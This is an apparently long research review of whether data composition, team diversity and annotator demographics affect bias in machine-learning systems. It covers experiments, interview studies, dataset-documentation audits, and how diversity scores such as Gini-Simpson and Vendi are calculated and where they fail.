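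Who supplies the labels for fine-tuning can affect a model's outputs. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Both differences were statistically significant. They did not spread to other behaviour, as training on women's ratings of toxicity did not significantly change emotional awareness. The experiment doesn't settle whose ratings a developer should use.

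Adding data from a group does not necessarily make a model represent that group better. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measures how well language models' answers represent those of surveyed populations. After fine-tuning intended to adapt models to German culture, the fit improved in 42.5% of comparisons across demographic groups and worsened in 49.7%. The corresponding figures for Mexican fine-tuning were 40.8% and 48.5%. Even within Germany, German fine-tuning improved the fit in only 18 of 48 comparisons. A process metric that recorded only the use of German data would have been misleading here.

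Correcting the data before fine-tuning can work when the task is narrow. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) used standard bias-removal methods on tables of personal data, then fine-tuned language models on the result. These models were fairer than models fine-tuned on the original tables.

### Whether diversity scores track performance

A more sophisticated measure of diversity might be a better guide than simple counts. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, using 108,076 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing and made five training sets from the rest: all of it, women only, men only, and the images from each of two scanners. They then trained models to detect pneumothorax.

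| Training set | Images | Images with pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86,460 | 306 | 0.796 |
| Men only | 43,625 | 196 | 0.813 |
| Women only | 42,823 | 110 | 0.762 |
| Philips scanner only | 43,047 | 270 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner only | 43,413 | 36 | 0.546 |

The researchers calculated eight diversity scores for each set. Some measured variation in the images, some in the radiologists' reports, and one in the patients' age, sex and scanning details. If diversity predicts performance, the most diverse sets should produce the best models.

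Most of the diversity scores correlated weakly with the AUC. Four of the image scores and the score for patient details, all of which can be calculated from the training set alone, had rank correlations between 0 and 0.4. The remaining image score had a correlation of about 0.7, but it compares the training images with a reference collection, here the test set. It therefore measures resemblance to the test data more than diversity, and developers can use it only if they already know what kind of data the model will be used on. A score for variety of meaning in the radiologists' reports had the highest correlation, 0.8. But its values for the five sets were identical to two decimal places, and with only five sets a random ranking would do at least as well one time in 15.

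By most of the scores, the men-only set was less diverse than the women-only set, but the model trained on men did better, even on women, with an AUC of 0.812 compared with 0.771. The most likely reason is that the men-only set contained nearly twice as many cases of the disease. Larrazabal and colleagues had kept the number of cases equal, but Sourget and colleagues did not. The test set included only 27 images of women with the disease, so the difference is uncertain.

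The scanners caused a bigger problem because pneumothorax was more than seven times as common in the Philips images as in the Imaging Dynamics images, so a model could use the scanner to predict pneumothorax. The model trained on everything had an AUC of 0.636 on Philips images and 0.525 on Imaging Dynamics images, both well below its overall 0.796. The overall AUC can be higher than both because 74 of the 77 positive test images came from the Philips scanner. Using only the scanner, a program that ranked every Philips image above every Imaging Dynamics image would get an AUC of about 0.73 on this test set.

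Adding a second scanner therefore made the data more diverse but also gave the model a shortcut, a clue that works in the dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. The shortcut raised the AUC that the researchers used to judge the diversity scores, so the experiment is a weaker test of those scores than it appears. It is still good evidence that developers should not assume a higher diversity score means a better model. When Sourget and colleagues interviewed a trainee radiologist about what makes a collection of X-rays diverse, the trainee named the scanner first and did not initially mention patient demographics.

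### Three defects that a count treats alike

Suppose the hiring tool's training data cover 500 people from each group. The counts would be equal even if managers had underrated group B, or if nearly all the qualified people in the data came from group A. Three defects need separate treatment: too few examples of a group, wrong labels for a group, and a link between group and label that the model should not rely on.

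If a group has too few examples, the remedy is adding new ones. This helps most when the model represents the groups differently, and less when it already learns about one group from the other's examples. Repeating existing examples is a poor substitute. In the retinal study, people in the oldest age group supplied only 2.5% of the images and had the lowest AUC, 0.55. When Alloula and colleagues showed the model images from the smaller age groups more often, the lowest AUC was 0.50, a difference small enough to be due to chance. None of the eight methods they tried consistently reduced the gaps between age groups or between centres.

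More data does not correct wrong labels, so developers have to relabel the data, choose a better target or select examples whose labels they trust. Weng and colleagues took the last approach. Their X-ray labels came from software that read hospital reports, and it could label a patient who was still ill "no finding" because the report said "no change from previous". When a patient had several images, the researchers preferred one labelled as showing disease. Performance improved considerably compared with choosing an image at random. They selected the test images in the same way, so some of the improvement may come from more accurate testing.

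Equalising the rate of favourable labels across groups can leave individual labels wrong. Favier and colleagues discuss hospitals that used medical costs to measure need, and point out that the labels have to change for the right patients. Raising the scores of randomly chosen patients from the underserved group would close the gap in average scores but could still send the wrong people to special care.

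If the training data contains a misleading link, such as one between a disease and a particular scanner, developers can weaken it by adding data from more people with the disease who were scanned on a different scanner. Reweighting the existing data can have the same effect. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* on a toy problem, using coloured digits in which 99% of the examples linked a digit to a colour. For text, developers can swap gendered words. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of pairing a sentence about a guy programming at his computer with the same sentence about a woman.

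Researchers have to know about a link in the training data before they can weaken it. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models did worse on patients with pneumothorax who had no chest drain, and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. Doctors use drains to treat pneumothorax, so the models had apparently learned to detect the treatment. Counting the women and men in the data would not reveal this. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment that varies the strength of the link between sex and a disease. It uses training sets in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, twice or five times as common in men, or found only in men.

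A skin cancer experiment shows how easily people can confuse these defects. In *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias*, Pope, Hassanuzzaman and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 3,623 images, 83% of which showed lighter skin. The model classified 27.5% of the lighter-skin images and 15.9% of the darker-skin images as malignant, an impact ratio of 0.58. They then trained on about 500 images, with equal numbers of each skin tone and roughly equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. The ratio rose to 0.68, still below the four-fifths threshold, and they concluded that imbalance was not the cause.

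Different base rates are another possible explanation. In the first experiment, 14.3% of the darker-skin test images were malignant, compared with 25.3% of the whole collection, so even a perfect model would have failed the four-fifths test. When selecting the smaller dataset, the researchers balanced skin tone and diagnosis separately, which left the link between them in place. If the 14.3% holds throughout the collection, about 33% of the smaller dataset's darker-skin images and 53% of its lighter-skin images would be malignant. The second model's rates were similar, at 34.2% and 50.0%. The model may also have missed more cancers in darker skin, but the impact ratio does not measure that.

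### How far the results extend

Most of these experiments use models far smaller than today's leading systems, on tasks with two possible answers. The results also depend on how the model is trained. In one study, Alloula and colleagues found that the effects of a group's share of the data were up to ten times as large when they trained whole models instead of only the last layer. A chatbot learns from far more varied data and then goes through several more stages of training, so a result from chest X-rays is weak evidence for or against a similar effect in a chatbot.

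The choice of test data also affects the result. A balanced test set isolates the effect of the training data, but as Raumanns and colleagues acknowledge, it does not predict performance in a real population. *Machine learning for medical imaging* argues that to predict that performance, the test data must match the patients on whom doctors will use the model. Researchers more often split one collection at random into training and test data, so any flaw in the collection affects both.

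A gap can come from the test data alone. Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on each of their two X-ray collections and tested them on both. Large gaps between women and men appeared only when they tested on the NIH images, whichever collection they had trained on. Someone who had used only the NIH images could have blamed the training data and collected more X-rays of women without closing the gap.

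Biased test labels can also make a successful remedy look like a failure. Favier and colleagues describe simulations in which other researchers created fair data, added bias, and trained models on the biased data with and without a fairness remedy. In some cases, the remedy made a model more accurate on the original fair data. A developer with only the biased data cannot run that check, and may abandon a remedy that worked because accuracy on the biased data fell.

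## Experiments and interviews on who builds the system

In each experiment on training data, the same researchers built every model they compared, so the results could not test the claim that diverse teams build less biased systems. Supporters of the claim rely on three mechanisms:

- Noticing harms: members of an affected group may spot a problem that their colleagues overlook. Kuhlman and colleagues suggest that designers of face analysis software may not think about skin colours unlike their own or those of most people around them.
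- Questioning assumptions: people with different backgrounds may dispute choices that a uniform team takes for granted, such as using medical costs to represent medical need.
- Making different errors: even if nobody's own work is less biased, the mistakes of dissimilar people may partly cancel out.

Noticing a harm or questioning an assumption helps only if colleagues listen. Errors can cancel out even among people who have never met, so error cancellation is the easiest mechanism to test.

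### An experiment with 400 engineers

The most informative experiment so far is reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked about 400 machine learning engineers each to write a program that predicts people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. Each engineer applied the program to 20,000 new people, making 8.2 million predictions in all. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's real score, whereas an employer learns only how the people it hired perform.

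About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded homework assignment. The rest were freelancers hired online. The bootcamp participants had an average of 1.2 years of work experience and the freelancers 3.9 years. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

1. Biased training data, in which some kinds of people were more likely than others to appear.
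2. Representative training data.
3. The biased data, with a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The biased data, with the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

In their registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. Under the plan, they also varied the incentives at random within each condition. Some students had to reach higher accuracy to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for doing better. They used the same representative test for all the programs, whatever data the students had trained them on.

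The researchers looked for bias by comparing predictions with real scores and by having each program assess pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. The second test isolates the direct effect of gender. The comparison with real scores is also necessary because a program could pass the second test and still underrate women, for example by penalising part-time work.

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from a change in the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to the incentives, presumably because an extra hour of work on good data improves a program more than an hour on biased data.

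The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by making their predictions less erratic, not less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The researchers could not randomly assign understanding, so the engineers who understood the paper may simply have been better programmers. Still, the reminder's weak effect on bias suggests that engineers who know bias is possible also need the skill to remove it.

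Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test uses reaction times to estimate how strongly someone links men with careers and women with family.

These results are less certain than the result about data. Researchers cannot randomly assign an engineer's gender, and the women who join a machine learning bootcamp may differ from the men in experience or training. About 29% of the engineers, or roughly 116 people, were women, and only about 5%, or 20 people, were Black or Latino. With samples of that size, the margin of error is at least about 0.2 standard deviations for the difference between women and men, and about 0.45 for the difference between Black or Latino engineers and the others. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for Black and Latino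 engineers. The researchers' four-page summary gives the direction of each result, but the only size it reports is the one-third figure.

The design also left engineers little opportunity to question assumptions, because the researchers had already decided what to predict, whom to test and which details to include. Many of the failures that advocates of diverse teams cite, such as using medical costs to measure need, come from decisions like these. The experiment is therefore good evidence about who writes less biased code for a fixed problem, but it provides almost no evidence about who would choose a better problem.

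### Averaged models and real teams

Demographics did matter in one respect. Two engineers from the same group tended to make similar prediction errors, especially if both were men. Averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program therefore improved performance more than averaging those of two men's programs.

The "teams" in this result consisted of programs that engineers had written separately, without discussing the task, dividing the work or criticising one another's choices. A real team usually builds one model together, and its members may talk each other into the same mistakes, which would remove the benefit.

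The arithmetic of averaging explains what the result can and cannot support. Suppose two programs have errors of the same typical size s, and the correlation between their errors is r. The typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + r)/2)

Averaging reduces error more when the errors are less alike. If s is 10 points, averaging reduces the error to 9.7 points when r is 0.9 and to 8.7 points when r is 0.5.

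Averaging does not cancel a bias that both programs share. If one program scores women 6 points below identical men and the other scores them 4 points below, the average scores them 5 points below. Programs written by women and by men seemed about equally biased, so mixing them should make predictions more accurate without closing the gap between identical candidates. Averaging would help more if the programs had different biases. If one underrated only women, by 6 points, and the other underrated only older people, by 6 points, the average would underrate each group by 3. Cowgill and colleagues' summary does not report whether the programs' biases differed in this way.

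VentureBeat misinterpreted the study and later corrected its headline and article, but the corrected version still concludes that more diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases". The experiment supports a claim about prediction errors. Whether the same holds for systematic gaps between groups depends on how the programs' biases differ.

A company that wants the benefit of averaging can have several engineers build models independently, measure how strongly the models' errors correlate on test data, and combine the least similar ones. It doesn't need to know anyone's gender, because error correlation is an outcome metric that directly measures how similar the models are, while a count of women and men would indicate this only roughly.

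### Students working in pairs

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) report a smaller experiment in which people did work together. They randomly assigned 54 software engineering students to 27 pairs. Each pair spent about an hour assessing 24 proposed features for a fictional bank's loan approval system, rating each from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). One feature would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny, and another would automate document checks. Three reviewers had already classified eight features as promoting fairness, eight as threatening it and eight as neutral, but the pairs did not see these classifications.

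Afterwards the students filled in anonymous questionnaires about themselves. The researchers then divided the pairs into 13 they called diverse, in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and 14 in which both students were heterosexual.

| Average per pair | Diverse pairs | Non-diverse pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting features rated 4 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fairness-threatening features rated 1 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
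| Pro-fairness score (sum of the two rows above) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors (promoting features rated 1, or threatening features rated 4) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence that diversity promotes fairness. The average pro-fairness scores differ by 0.42 out of a possible 16. If one diverse pair had made six fewer pro-fairness decisions, the diverse group would have had the lower average. The researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance, because they considered the sample too small. The diverse pairs also scored higher on only one of the two parts of the score. They rejected more harmful features but gave top priority to fewer helpful ones.

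The difference in errors is even less reliable. Each pair rated 16 features that bore on fairness, so any rating that was neither correct nor in the middle of the scale must have been an error. Subtracting the reported numbers of correct and middle ratings from 16 leaves 2.23 errors per diverse pair and 2.21 per non-diverse pair, but the table shows more errors for non-diverse pairs.

After the sessions, Magalhães and colleagues chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation because this divided them into groups of similar size. They acknowledge that this could introduce confounding, since the pairs may also have differed in gender, race or other characteristics. They also counted a pair as diverse even if both students were LGBTQIA+, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of mixing perspectives from the effect of having LGBTQIA+ people in the room. To separate them, researchers would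 need to compare mixed pairs with pairs in which both students are LGBTQIA+ and pairs in which neither is, with enough pairs of each kind.

The researchers found that, in the students' written reasons, diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion, while the others were more pragmatic and focused on business goals. But the groups overlapped considerably. One diverse pair looked for features that would reduce the bank's risks and raise its profit, and one non-diverse pair avoided anything that might introduce prejudice. The experiment ended with a list of priorities, so it doesn't show whether either group would have built a fairer loan system.

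### What practitioners report

Interviews can explore how colleagues influence each other on a real project, which these experiments left out. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes collected accounts from 25 professionals at one software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The participants worked on four AI projects, including a sign language translator and a face recognition system for a cosmetics company. They credited diverse teams with six benefits: spotting bias, encouraging empathy, addressing systemic discrimination, making decisions more inclusive, combining expertise and guarding against bias in general.

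Some of the accounts describe specific events. One team had treated accessibility as a side issue until a deaf colleague's presence led it to rethink how people would interact with its product. Another participant's team revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, and other visible skin conditions. If the accounts are accurate, they show that the mechanisms can work, since in each case someone noticed a problem and the team acted on it.

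Many of the other statements are general beliefs and do not refer to any system that turned out more or less biased. For example, one participant thought that any team lacking diversity was more likely to build systems with cognitive bias.

No participant emphasised drawbacks of team diversity, although de Souza Santos and colleagues cite other research in which diverse software teams had communication problems and more conflict. They suggest that their participants, who were not anonymous to the interviewers, may have given socially desirable answers. The subject may also have encouraged praise, because the interviewers asked how diversity helps to identify and reduce bias, a goal almost everyone considers good.

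*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* reaches the same conclusion, listing uniform teams among six warning signs of bias, but the two papers probably share one set of interviews, so readers should not count them as independent confirmation. Both describe the same four projects, interviews in the same five weeks of 2024, and 25 participants with an identical breakdown by gender, role, education, experience, ethnicity and disability. Several quotations are nearly the same. *Bias Smells* adds observations of two internal chat groups and testing documents from one project, but its published evidence about uniform teams consists of interview quotations.

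Researchers can use self-reports to learn what people on a project noticed and to identify mechanisms worth testing. But people cannot report harms they did not notice, so self-reports cannot show how often diverse teams miss the same problems. They also cannot show what a different team would have done. To find that out, researchers would need to give the same open-ended problem to several real teams and measure bias in the finished systems.

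The story of the deaf colleague also leaves unclear which kind of diversity mattered. A deaf person on a sign language project brings knowledge of the task as well as a different background. The company might have gained some of that knowledge by hiring deaf testers or consulting deaf users, and a team varied in age, race and gender might have had none of it.

### Who labels the data

Annotators, the people who label examples for training or testing, also help build a system. They are easier to study than engineers because many annotators can label the same item. Most research on annotators concerns toxic language, where people often disagree about what is offensive.

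*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes two collections of ratings that record who the raters were. In one, 123 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 350 conversations. In the other, 17,172 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments, with about five ratings for each comment. A standard measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

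alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.24 for the conversations and 0.27 for the comments, so raters disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have by answering at random.

Demographics probably explain only part of this. Of the five datasets analyzed in the paper, the safety conversations had the weakest link between raters' demographics and their answers, so knowing the shares of women and men among those raters would reveal little about the labels. Because the link varies with the task, a developer cannot assume that a balanced panel of raters matters equally for every kind of label.

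When a developer combines ratings into a single label, a moderate difference between groups of raters can grow. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would call a certain comment toxic, and the label is the majority view of five raters. A panel of five women would label the comment toxic 68% of the time and a panel of five men 32% of the time, so the vote widens the gap from 20 points to about 37. With 123 raters, the gap is wider still, with an all-female panel calling the comment toxic about 99% of the time and an all-male panel about 1%. Adding raters reduces random variation but does not correct for recruiting them all from one group.

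A record of who the annotators were is incomplete without the rule that turned their ratings into labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), for example, converts numerical ratings into yes-or-no labels by counting any score above zero as toxic or hateful, so a rater who thinks a comment is slightly rude has the same influence as one who thinks it is vicious.

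Datasets for similar purposes can have very different annotators. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) describes one collection in which about 28% of the annotators were white and 29% were college-educated, and another in which 75% were white and 67% were college-educated. The first group judged whether posts were toxic, and the second rated how offensive comments were on a five-point scale. If models trained on the two collections behaved differently, the cause could be the annotators, the question they were asked, or both.

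Some recent datasets disclose who labeled them. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its 16 annotators were all men from the same country with training in machine learning, and that most were not native English speakers. Anyone who plans to reuse the labels can therefore see that no woman helped judge what counts as toxic, which they could not learn from the labels alone. This does not prove that the labels are wrong.

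*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset in six languages, also records whether annotators had been targets of toxic language. Of the 16 who answered, 11 had not. This experience may be more relevant to the labels than age or gender. But each language had three annotators, too few to separate the effect of such experience from one individual's habits.

Recruitment also affects which groups researchers study. *ModelCitizens* (2025) took posts from a collection covering 13 groups vulnerable to online hate, then kept only those about eight groups. It chose these eight partly because the recruitment platform had enough members of each. A group with few members on the platform may therefore be missing from both the annotators and the posts.

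There is a stronger case for recording who labelled the data than for recording who wrote the code. Annotators' judgments go directly into the labels, and an experiment described in the previous section found small but significant differences between models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings. An engineer's background affects a system through many later decisions, any of which colleagues can reverse.

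### What a team metric would count

A company that wants to report the diversity of its team first has to decide what diversity means. De Souza Santos and colleagues distinguish social diversity (such as gender, age and race) from informational diversity (training and experience) and value diversity (beliefs and goals). *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) argues that concepts of diversity have different rationales, and that the rationale should determine the measure. A company that wants to notice harms to deaf users would check whether anyone on the team knows how deaf people would use the product, while one that wants political representation would compare the team with the population that the system affects.

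A common formula for diversity squares each group's share of the team, adds the squares, and subtracts the total from 1. A team of eight men and two women gets 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. A team of two men and eight women gets the same score, although they might differ greatly in what they notice about a product for women. Scores for small teams are also unstable, since replacing one member of a team of five can change a group's share by 20 percentage points.

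A team's measured diversity depends on who counts as a member. Suppose ten engineers design a hiring tool and two of them are women. If the company also counts its 20 annotators, 14 of whom are women, the share of women rises from 20% to 53% without any change in who makes the design decisions. A company could also easily game the metric without lying by counting a manager who approves the budget but never sees the model, or by reporting the team's makeup on the day it was most diverse.

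Rachel Thomas objected that diversity statistics, even when reported honestly, do not record whose advice the team followed. A participant in the interview study worried that ethics reviews could become superficial if the people conducting them were not really diverse.

A better record would list each concern, who raised it, what the team decided and why. Such a record of Sidewalk Labs' consultation with Indigenous people would have shown that the company adopted none of their advice. Managers could game this too, by accepting trivial suggestions and leaving serious objections out of the log. But an outsider can check a specific entry against the finished product, which isn't possible with a percentage.

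### Limits on collecting and using the data

Companies also face legal limits. European Union data protection law bars organisations from processing information about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Consent is hard to rely on at work, because employees may feel unable to refuse their employer. American law generally allows employers to collect statistics on race and sex, but bars them from using either to decide whom to hire or assign to a project. A manager who learned that a team had no Black members could advertise the next opening more widely, but could not reserve it for a Black engineer.

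These rules make a team metric awkward to use as a target. A developer who finds too few images of women can collect more, but an employer has fewer lawful ways to increase the number of women on a team, and most of them are slow. Employers have more freedom to select for knowledge the job requires, such as fluency in sign language, or to pay a range of outside users to test a product.

Privacy is a practical problem even where collection is legal. Magalhães and colleagues waited until after the task to ask about sexual orientation, because they could not expect people to disclose it on request. If only six members of a ten-person team answer the question, the team's composition remains unknown. Publishing the answers can also expose people. *ToxiREX* gives details such as age range, nationality, politics and sexual orientation for individual annotators, many of them students or staff. Colleagues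 might recognise someone from that combination even without a name. Reporting only totals protects people better, but in a team of five, a total of one may still identify that person.

### Reasons that do not depend on less biased systems

None of this evidence is an argument against diverse teams. Advocates have other reasons for wanting them, and some of those reasons would hold even if a team's makeup had no effect on how biased its systems were.

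One reason to examine who builds AI systems is fair access to the work. AI development is well paid and influential, but women made up only 18% of researchers publishing at AI conferences, according to a talk at the 2019 workshop that Mishra and colleagues summarise. If discrimination or hostile working conditions keep people out, that is unfair to them regardless of the effect on the products. Kuhlman and colleagues argue that algorithmic fairness researchers contradict their goals if they accept such gaps in their own field.

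Another reason is that developers decide which problems to work on and which groups to test, and people affected by those decisions may want a share in making them. This argument does not depend on those people making technically better choices. But a few unelected employees from a group cannot speak for everyone in it.

Kuhlman and colleagues reviewed papers from two 2019 conferences on AI ethics and found that 44 of 57 experiments concerned race or gender, despite the shortage of women and Black and Latino people in computing. People can evidently study discrimination against groups they do not belong to, although researchers at ethics conferences may be more diverse than the field as a whole.

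If the concern is fair access to jobs, the share of women on a team is close to an outcome metric for the company's own hiring, rather than a proxy for bias in the product. The company should compare it with the share of women among qualified applicants, as an auditor would when testing a hiring tool.

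## Reviews of what developers record about their data

Nobody can calculate the share of women in a dataset, or find out who labelled it, unless its developers recorded those facts. Researchers have reviewed dataset papers, model documentation and company reports to see how often developers record such facts and how much of what they record an outsider can check.

### Datasets that claim to be diverse

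The most detailed review is *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024). It covers 135 image and text datasets introduced in papers that mentioned diversity or bias in the title or abstract, so their documentation might be better than average. Zhao and colleagues searched leading conferences on computer vision, language processing, machine learning and fairness for such papers published up to September 2022, screened them by hand, then picked the datasets at random. Three reviewers coded the same three datasets to settle their definitions, then divided the other 132 among themselves.

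Diversity in most of these datasets had little to do with protected groups. In 58 datasets, it meant variety of content, such as objects, camera angles or vocabulary. In 26 it meant variety in where the data came from, and in 18 variety of topic. Only 16 were meant to vary in the people they showed or described, and only two in their annotators. Even creators who meant the same thing by diversity measured it differently. Two image datasets were both described as having diverse weather, but one had nine weather categories and the other had three.

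| What the paper did | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Explained why the data needed to be diverse | 52.9% |
| Described how the creators checked quality | 56.3% |
| Gave details about annotators, such as their training or pay | 36.8% |
| Discussed drawbacks of the collection method | 25.2% |

The first and third figures seem to leave out datasets to which the question did not apply, such as those meant only to reduce bias.

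Basic facts about collection were often missing too. Of 21 datasets that researchers collected in the real world, for example by driving a car fitted with cameras, 13 lacked information about who captured the data, where and when. Papers on data taken from the web often left out the search terms. Searches for "doctor" and "female doctor" would return very different pictures, and a reader could not tell which search had produced the dataset.

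Zhao and colleagues also found, without giving a count, that creators rarely checked whether their data were diverse in the way they claimed. About half of the papers evaluated the dataset by how well a model performed on it. Good performance does not show that the data are diverse, since a model can do well by learning a shortcut.

These figures probably understate what the creators knew. The reviewers relied on the main text of each paper, so they counted a fact as missing if it appeared only in an appendix or a datasheet. Only 40 of the 135 papers had a dataset as their main contribution. In the rest, the dataset shared space with a new model or method. Only one person coded each of the 132 datasets, so there is no measure of agreement between reviewers.

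Better records would not have filled gaps in the data. The paper describing one collection of English-language tweets states that it could include only countries with enough available local workers. The collection covers six countries, including the United States and Australia, but omits others where people speak English, such as Botswana and Singapore. Readers of the paper can see this gap, but a model trained on the collection still has no tweets from the omitted countries to learn from.

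### A well-documented example

Zhao and colleagues then examined one dataset closely. They chose Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, partly because its documentation was clear. It contains 11 million photographs and 1.1 billion masks, which are outlines marking the objects in them. Its datasheet emphasised that the pictures came from a wider range of places than those in earlier datasets, with the goal of making models fairer. Its creators measured diversity in five ways:

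- Country: software looked for place names in each photograph's caption. It can make mistakes, because "Georgia" is both a country and an American state.
- Wealth: each photograph got the World Bank's income category for its country. A picture of a rich suburb in a poor country therefore counts as coming from a poor place.
- Object size: the square root of the share of the image that the mask covers.
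- Object complexity: 1 minus the mask's area divided by the area of the smallest shape without dents that encloses it. A plain square scores 0 and a starfish scores much higher.
- Number of objects: the number of masks in the image.

These definitions are precise enough for others to repeat the calculations, which Zhao and colleagues count as a strength. The collection process is harder to repeat because Meta obtained the photographs through another company and did not disclose the photographers' instructions. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the variety came from deliberate planning or from having 11 million pictures, which matters to a developer who can afford only 10,000.

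The dataset's creators based their argument about fairness on geography, but they showed only how many photographs came from each country. They checked the object masks more thoroughly, comparing their size, shape and number with those in earlier datasets. Zhao and colleagues recommend also checking whether objects look different from region to region, since photographs of the same imported car add little diversity even if they were taken in different countries.

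### Calculating diversity from shares

If a developer has recorded each group's share of a dataset, a reviewer can calculate the Gini-Simpson index, the simplest diversity score. As for teams, the formula is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For a dataset that is 90% men and 10% women, the index is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18. For an even split, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.50, the highest possible value for two groups. The index is the probability that two records drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, come from different groups.

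The index does not depend on the size of the dataset. It is 0.18 whether there are 10 women among 100 people or 100,000 among a million, although the second dataset gives a model far more to learn from. Like a simple count, it is also unaffected by the labels.

The choice of categories also changes the score. If half the faces in a dataset belong to white people and half to Asian people, the index is 0.50. If the developer then splits the second category equally into East Asian and South Asian, the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, and the index rises to 0.625 even though the photographs are the same.

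### Calculating diversity from similarity

Many datasets have no group labels, and some kinds of variety do not divide neatly into categories. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, uses the similarity between items instead. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a function that rates the similarity of any two items, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common.
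2. Put the ratings for every pair of the n items in a table and divide each one by n.
3. Calculate the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and are more equal when the items have less in common.
4. Combine them as follows:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result can be read as the effective number of different items. Two identical photographs score 1, and two with nothing in common score 2. Two photographs with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. The score can also measure how evenly people are divided between groups. If people in the same group count as identical and people in different groups count as completely different, a 90/10 split between two groups scores 1.38 and an even split scores 2.

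The Vendi score depends on how similarity is calculated. Sourget and colleagues, whose chest X-ray experiment found that most diversity scores correlated only weakly with performance, also tested the Vendi score on handwritten digits. They used software to thin or thicken the strokes, then calculated similarity in three ways, using pixel brightness, edge directions, and features that another model extracted. The table shows the scores from the first two methods for some of the sets.

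| Set of digits | Vendi score from pixels | Vendi score from edges |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.64 | 9.70 |
| Thin | 38.23 | 9.66 |
| Thick | 13.89 | 10.20 |
| Plain and thin together | 30.45 | 9.84 |

Of the nine sets tested, the set of thick digits was the least diverse when measured by pixels and the most diverse when measured by edges. Thick strokes probably overlap more, which makes the pixels more alike. Both scores are correct, but a developer could pick whichever made the dataset look more diverse.

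In the last row, the set with both plain and thin digits has a lower pixel-based score than the thin digits alone, although it contains more kinds of digit. The Vendi score depends on both the number of kinds and how evenly the items are spread, so adding a new kind that is fairly uniform can lower it. This is another problem, because a developer who collected data to maximise the score would leave the plain digits out.

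Researchers often use another model to measure similarity, which introduces that model's flaws. Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Data* that several popular image scores depend on a model trained on ImageNet, in which nearly half the pictures came from the United States. Such a model might represent pictures of two very different Pakistani weddings as almost identical, and the score would understate the variety in a Pakistani dataset. Scores that rely on different models also can't be compared with one another.

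### Checking the scores for language data

Disputes about diversity are common in research on language models. The creators of one well-known set of language tests described it as covering "a diverse range of text genres", and other researchers later called it "hardly diverse". Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, argue that such disputes persist because researchers seldom state what they are measuring. They borrow three components from ecology:

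- Richness is the number of kinds, such as the number of dialects in a collection of posts.
- Evenness is how equally the posts are divided among them.
- Disparity is how different the dialects are from one another.

A collection with 970 posts in standard English and 10 in each of three dialects is as rich as one with 250 posts in each of the four varieties, but much less even. Adding a million posts from the web cannot reduce a collection's richness, but it will make the collection less even if nearly all of them are in standard English. Developers should therefore not assume that a larger dataset is more diverse, an assumption some of the creators in Zhao and colleagues' review made.

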